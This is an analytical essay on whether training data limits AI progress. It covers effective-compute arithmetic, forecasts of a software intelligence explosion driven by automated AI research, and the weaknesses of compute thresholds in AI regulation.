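The example combines numbers that aren't comparable. The 66 percent comes from small models and easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, while the threefold trend comes from the loss of much larger models. Patel and Han's joint gain was only 1.57 times a year, and nobody knows whether the progress missing from that figure divides between data and recipes in the same way.

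Even within the experiment, data's share of the joint gain depends on which upgrade comes first, because the gains overlap. The share is 92 percent if the data is upgraded first and 52 percent if the recipe is. If data stopped improving, effective compute would grow 5.5-fold a year using the 92 percent share or 8.5-fold using the 52 percent share, instead of 7.3-fold.

The rate of software progress is even less certain. Anson Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. Keeping data's share at 66 percent gives:

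| Software progress per year | Growth with data | Growth without | Years to a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 6.4× | 4.0 → 5.0 |
| 3× | 15× | 7.3× | 3.4 → 4.6 |
| 10× | 50× | 11× | 2.4 → 3.8 |
| 50× | 250× | 19× | 1.7 → 3.1 |

The delay is 1 to 1.5 years in every row, less than I would have guessed from the change in growth rates. It would be much longer if data were a limit.

Training compute may not keep growing at its present rate either. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 4 to 6 times a year (90 percent interval). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* warns that the top developers may soon own so much of the world's compute that their share can grow only about as fast as chip production. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. If training compute slowed to that rate while software kept improving threefold a year, effective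 compute would grow 7.5 times a year, almost exactly the same as if all progress in data stopped instead.

The least realistic assumption is that progress stops suddenly. In the Dwarkesh Podcast write-up of their experiment, Patel and Han describe filtering as using up a finite stock, but they have no particular reason to expect a stall. OpenAI's pre-training loss also fell faster in 2026 than before.

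### Compute as a common currency

Forecasters defended leaving out data as a separate input well before anyone had run these experiments. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a 2023 post by the software engineer snewman on the forum LessWrong, argued that self-improving AI systems would not necessarily improve faster and faster. In the discussion of Davidson's model that followed, snewman expected training data to hold progress back, especially near human level, where AI systems would have less left to learn from text written by people.

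Replying in the comments under *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an OpenAI employee agreed that the model ignores possible data bottlenecks and that timelines would be longer if data turned out to be the bottleneck. But the employee thought compute was important enough to be the unit in which forecasters measure the other inputs.

Measuring data and compute in the same unit makes sense while a developer can substitute one for the other. If a better dataset saves as much training time as doubling the number of chips, the forecaster can count it as a doubling of compute. But extra compute becomes a weaker substitute for new data as the developer repeats the same text, and no amount of compute can recover unpredictable facts that are missing from the data, such as last year's lottery numbers.

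The employee's other reply was that advanced AI would generate its own data. Mathematicians already do this by proving things and learning from one another's proofs, and a large population of capable AI systems could do the same. Better algorithms might also need less data, since the human brain seems to learn from far less than language models do. Three years later, mathematics looks like a good example, given what models have since proved. It is also the most favourable case, because a proof checker rejects a bad proof however persuasive it is, while AI lawyers learning from one another's arguments would have no such check.

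The employee expected reliance on human data to slow progress only slightly, partly because a model needs to reach human level, not exceed it, to automate human work. This is a fair answer to the worry that models will run out of people who can teach them, but it doesn't address work that people do all the time without recording how they do it.

### Longer timelines or shorter ones

Treating data as a separate input doesn't always push forecasts in the same direction. Millidge thinks it should lengthen timelines, but only slightly. He argues that if developers must pay experts to demonstrate every skill, the models lack the general ability to learn that a human-level AI would need, and covering all human work this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

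*Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, a LessWrong post written soon after the *AI 2027* scenario appeared, argues that the scenario's forecasters overlooked how little suitable data exists for training models on long pieces of reasoning. In 2023, snewman had similarly argued that the web has plenty of finished text but few records of someone thinking through a problem for a week or debugging a complex program, so models were unlikely to do such work well enough for practical use by 2027.

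For software, developers have largely overcome this shortage. By METR's measure, public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The missing records mattered less than expected where a model could practise and a program could grade the result. The argument that a model cannot learn without examples to copy was wrong in these cases, but it may still hold for long projects in management or law.

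Data could also shorten timelines. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast article, Ryan Greenblatt noted that many past improvements in datasets look like work an automated researcher could do. It would train small models on different selections of text, compare the results, and repeat. If most pre-training progress came from experiments like these, that progress could speed up a lot once AI does the research. A forecast that adds time because data matters, but assumes people will keep doing the data work by hand, leaves out this possible speedup.

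### When AI does the research

Treating data as a separate input matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do better research, and progress accelerates without many new chips. In the Dwarkesh Podcast debate, Greenblatt expected AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and then to make four or five years of progress in one year.

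Patel and Greenblatt imagined automated researchers in GPT-3's day trying to match Anthropic's Mythos, which took a little over a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-3. The researchers would have had to discover all the software improvements made between the two models, then find another thousandfold improvement to make up for the missing chips. If two thirds of that thousandfold improvement came from data, as in the experiment, better data would have to supply a factor of about 90 and better recipes a factor of 11.

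Such progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips if the returns to research, $r$, are greater than 1. Here $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1.

Ho thinks these estimates give research too much credit, because some of the measured progress came from larger training runs, which would not be available in a software explosion. In his Epoch AI essay, he suggests that an explosion might still be possible "just by building better RL environments", since improvements in data may depend less on the size of the run, though he adds that they could depend on it too. Improvements in filtering clearly do, since the best filter becomes less strict as training runs grow. On balance, he expects limited compute to prevent an explosion, but without much confidence.

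Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that the quantity of data would not prevent an intelligence explosion, because researchers can reuse the same dataset in every experiment and couldn't train on vastly more text anyway with a fixed stock of chips.

Data quality is harder to increase. Until now, developers have mostly raised it by extracting what people already know, through filtering, hiring experts and building tasks from existing software. Past what Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling", AI systems would have to construct better examples than any person has produced. They would also lack training data on new developments in their own field. Today's models learned how the transformer works from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, but nothing similar would exist for a design that an AI invented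 last week. The AI could write a paper about its design, but models that learn slowly would need far more data than that.

Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose one step would take four months and the next one month. If the lack of human data makes each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second six weeks, so the second is still four times as fast. Forethought concludes that data is unlikely to more than double the length of the explosion.

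This depends on the handicap staying about the same. If the second step took six times as long as it would with human data, instead of one and a half times, it would also take six months, and there would be no acceleration. I don't see a strong reason to expect the handicap to grow that much, but it isn't obvious that it will stay constant, since each new design takes the field further from anything people have written about.

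The problem is harder if one source of improvement runs out instead of becoming more expensive. If data supplied 66 percent of past software progress and then stopped contributing, $r$ would fall to about a third of its measured value. An estimate of 2 would become 0.7, too low to sustain the explosion. Forethought accepts that data quality may explain much of the measured progress, but thinks that tasks with checkable answers and longer reasoning can keep raising it. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether models can make better training data for AI research than people can. Many results in that field are easy to measure, but good judgement about what to try next is not.

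One reader of the essay pressed this last point, arguing that good research judgement may require learning from few examples, as people do, because it has to keep up with a changing field. In that case, an explosion could not start until models learned about as efficiently as humans. Davidson, now at Forethought, expects new methods to solve this quickly because humans show that it is possible, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. But that is weak evidence about when it will happen, because the human brain showed the same thing in 1960.

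Forethought thinks data matters more before and after an intelligence explosion than during one. Beforehand, the need for data could significantly delay the automation of AI research if practice on one kind of task continues to transfer poorly to others. Afterward, AI would still need to learn the rest of the economy's jobs. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, a model would have over 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. But companies might refuse to share these records with a firm that could then help their competitors, and some skills can't be recorded until somebody tries them.

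### Rules that count FLOP

Governments have also used training compute as a proxy for capability. A 2023 US executive order set reporting requirements for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations.

Hooker (2024) calls compute thresholds shortsighted in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that better data reduces the compute a model needs, that methods applied after training can change its risks, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at a given scale. Neither government justified the threshold it chose. Few models exceeded either threshold at the time, although models in use already posed risks.

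Some of her evidence overstates the case. She points out that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily beats Falcon with 180 billion. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters, but Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the $6ND$ rule, training took $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for Llama 3 and $4 \times 10^{24}$ for Falcon, so the saving in compute was about fivefold. That is still enough to move a model from well above a threshold to well below it.

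The problem also grows with time. If software improves threefold a year, three years after a government sets a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, developers can match the models it had in mind with about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Something like this has already happened, since some of the record-setting Claude models of 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Regulators also can't use compute to tell the released Kimi K3.1 Pro from the version trained with cyberattack material, although the second version solved clearly more of the hacking tasks.

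A shortage of data would cause the opposite error. If developers trained larger and larger models on the same text, compute would rise faster than capability, and a fixed compute threshold would cover models that were hardly more dangerous than their predecessors.

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they are practical. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, but nobody can test the model until it exists. Compute is also expensive and fairly easy to count, while data quality has no unit and depends on the test used. A threshold can exempt thousands of small developers at almost no cost and leave the detailed judgement to later tests. The AI Act works partly this way, since it lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including the quality or size of its dataset.

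This defence is stronger for new abilities than for copied ones. The first model to reach a dangerous ability will probably come from a developer with a lot of compute. A smaller model trained on its outputs may then gain the same ability with a fraction of the compute, and a rule that counts only the compute used to train the second model would miss it.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one reset each year to a percentile of the models released, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. The index is more promising because it could include tests of the abilities that governments worry about. A percentile adjusts automatically, but it flags the same share of models whether or not any of them is dangerous, and a developer can't be sure in advance whether a new model will exceed it.
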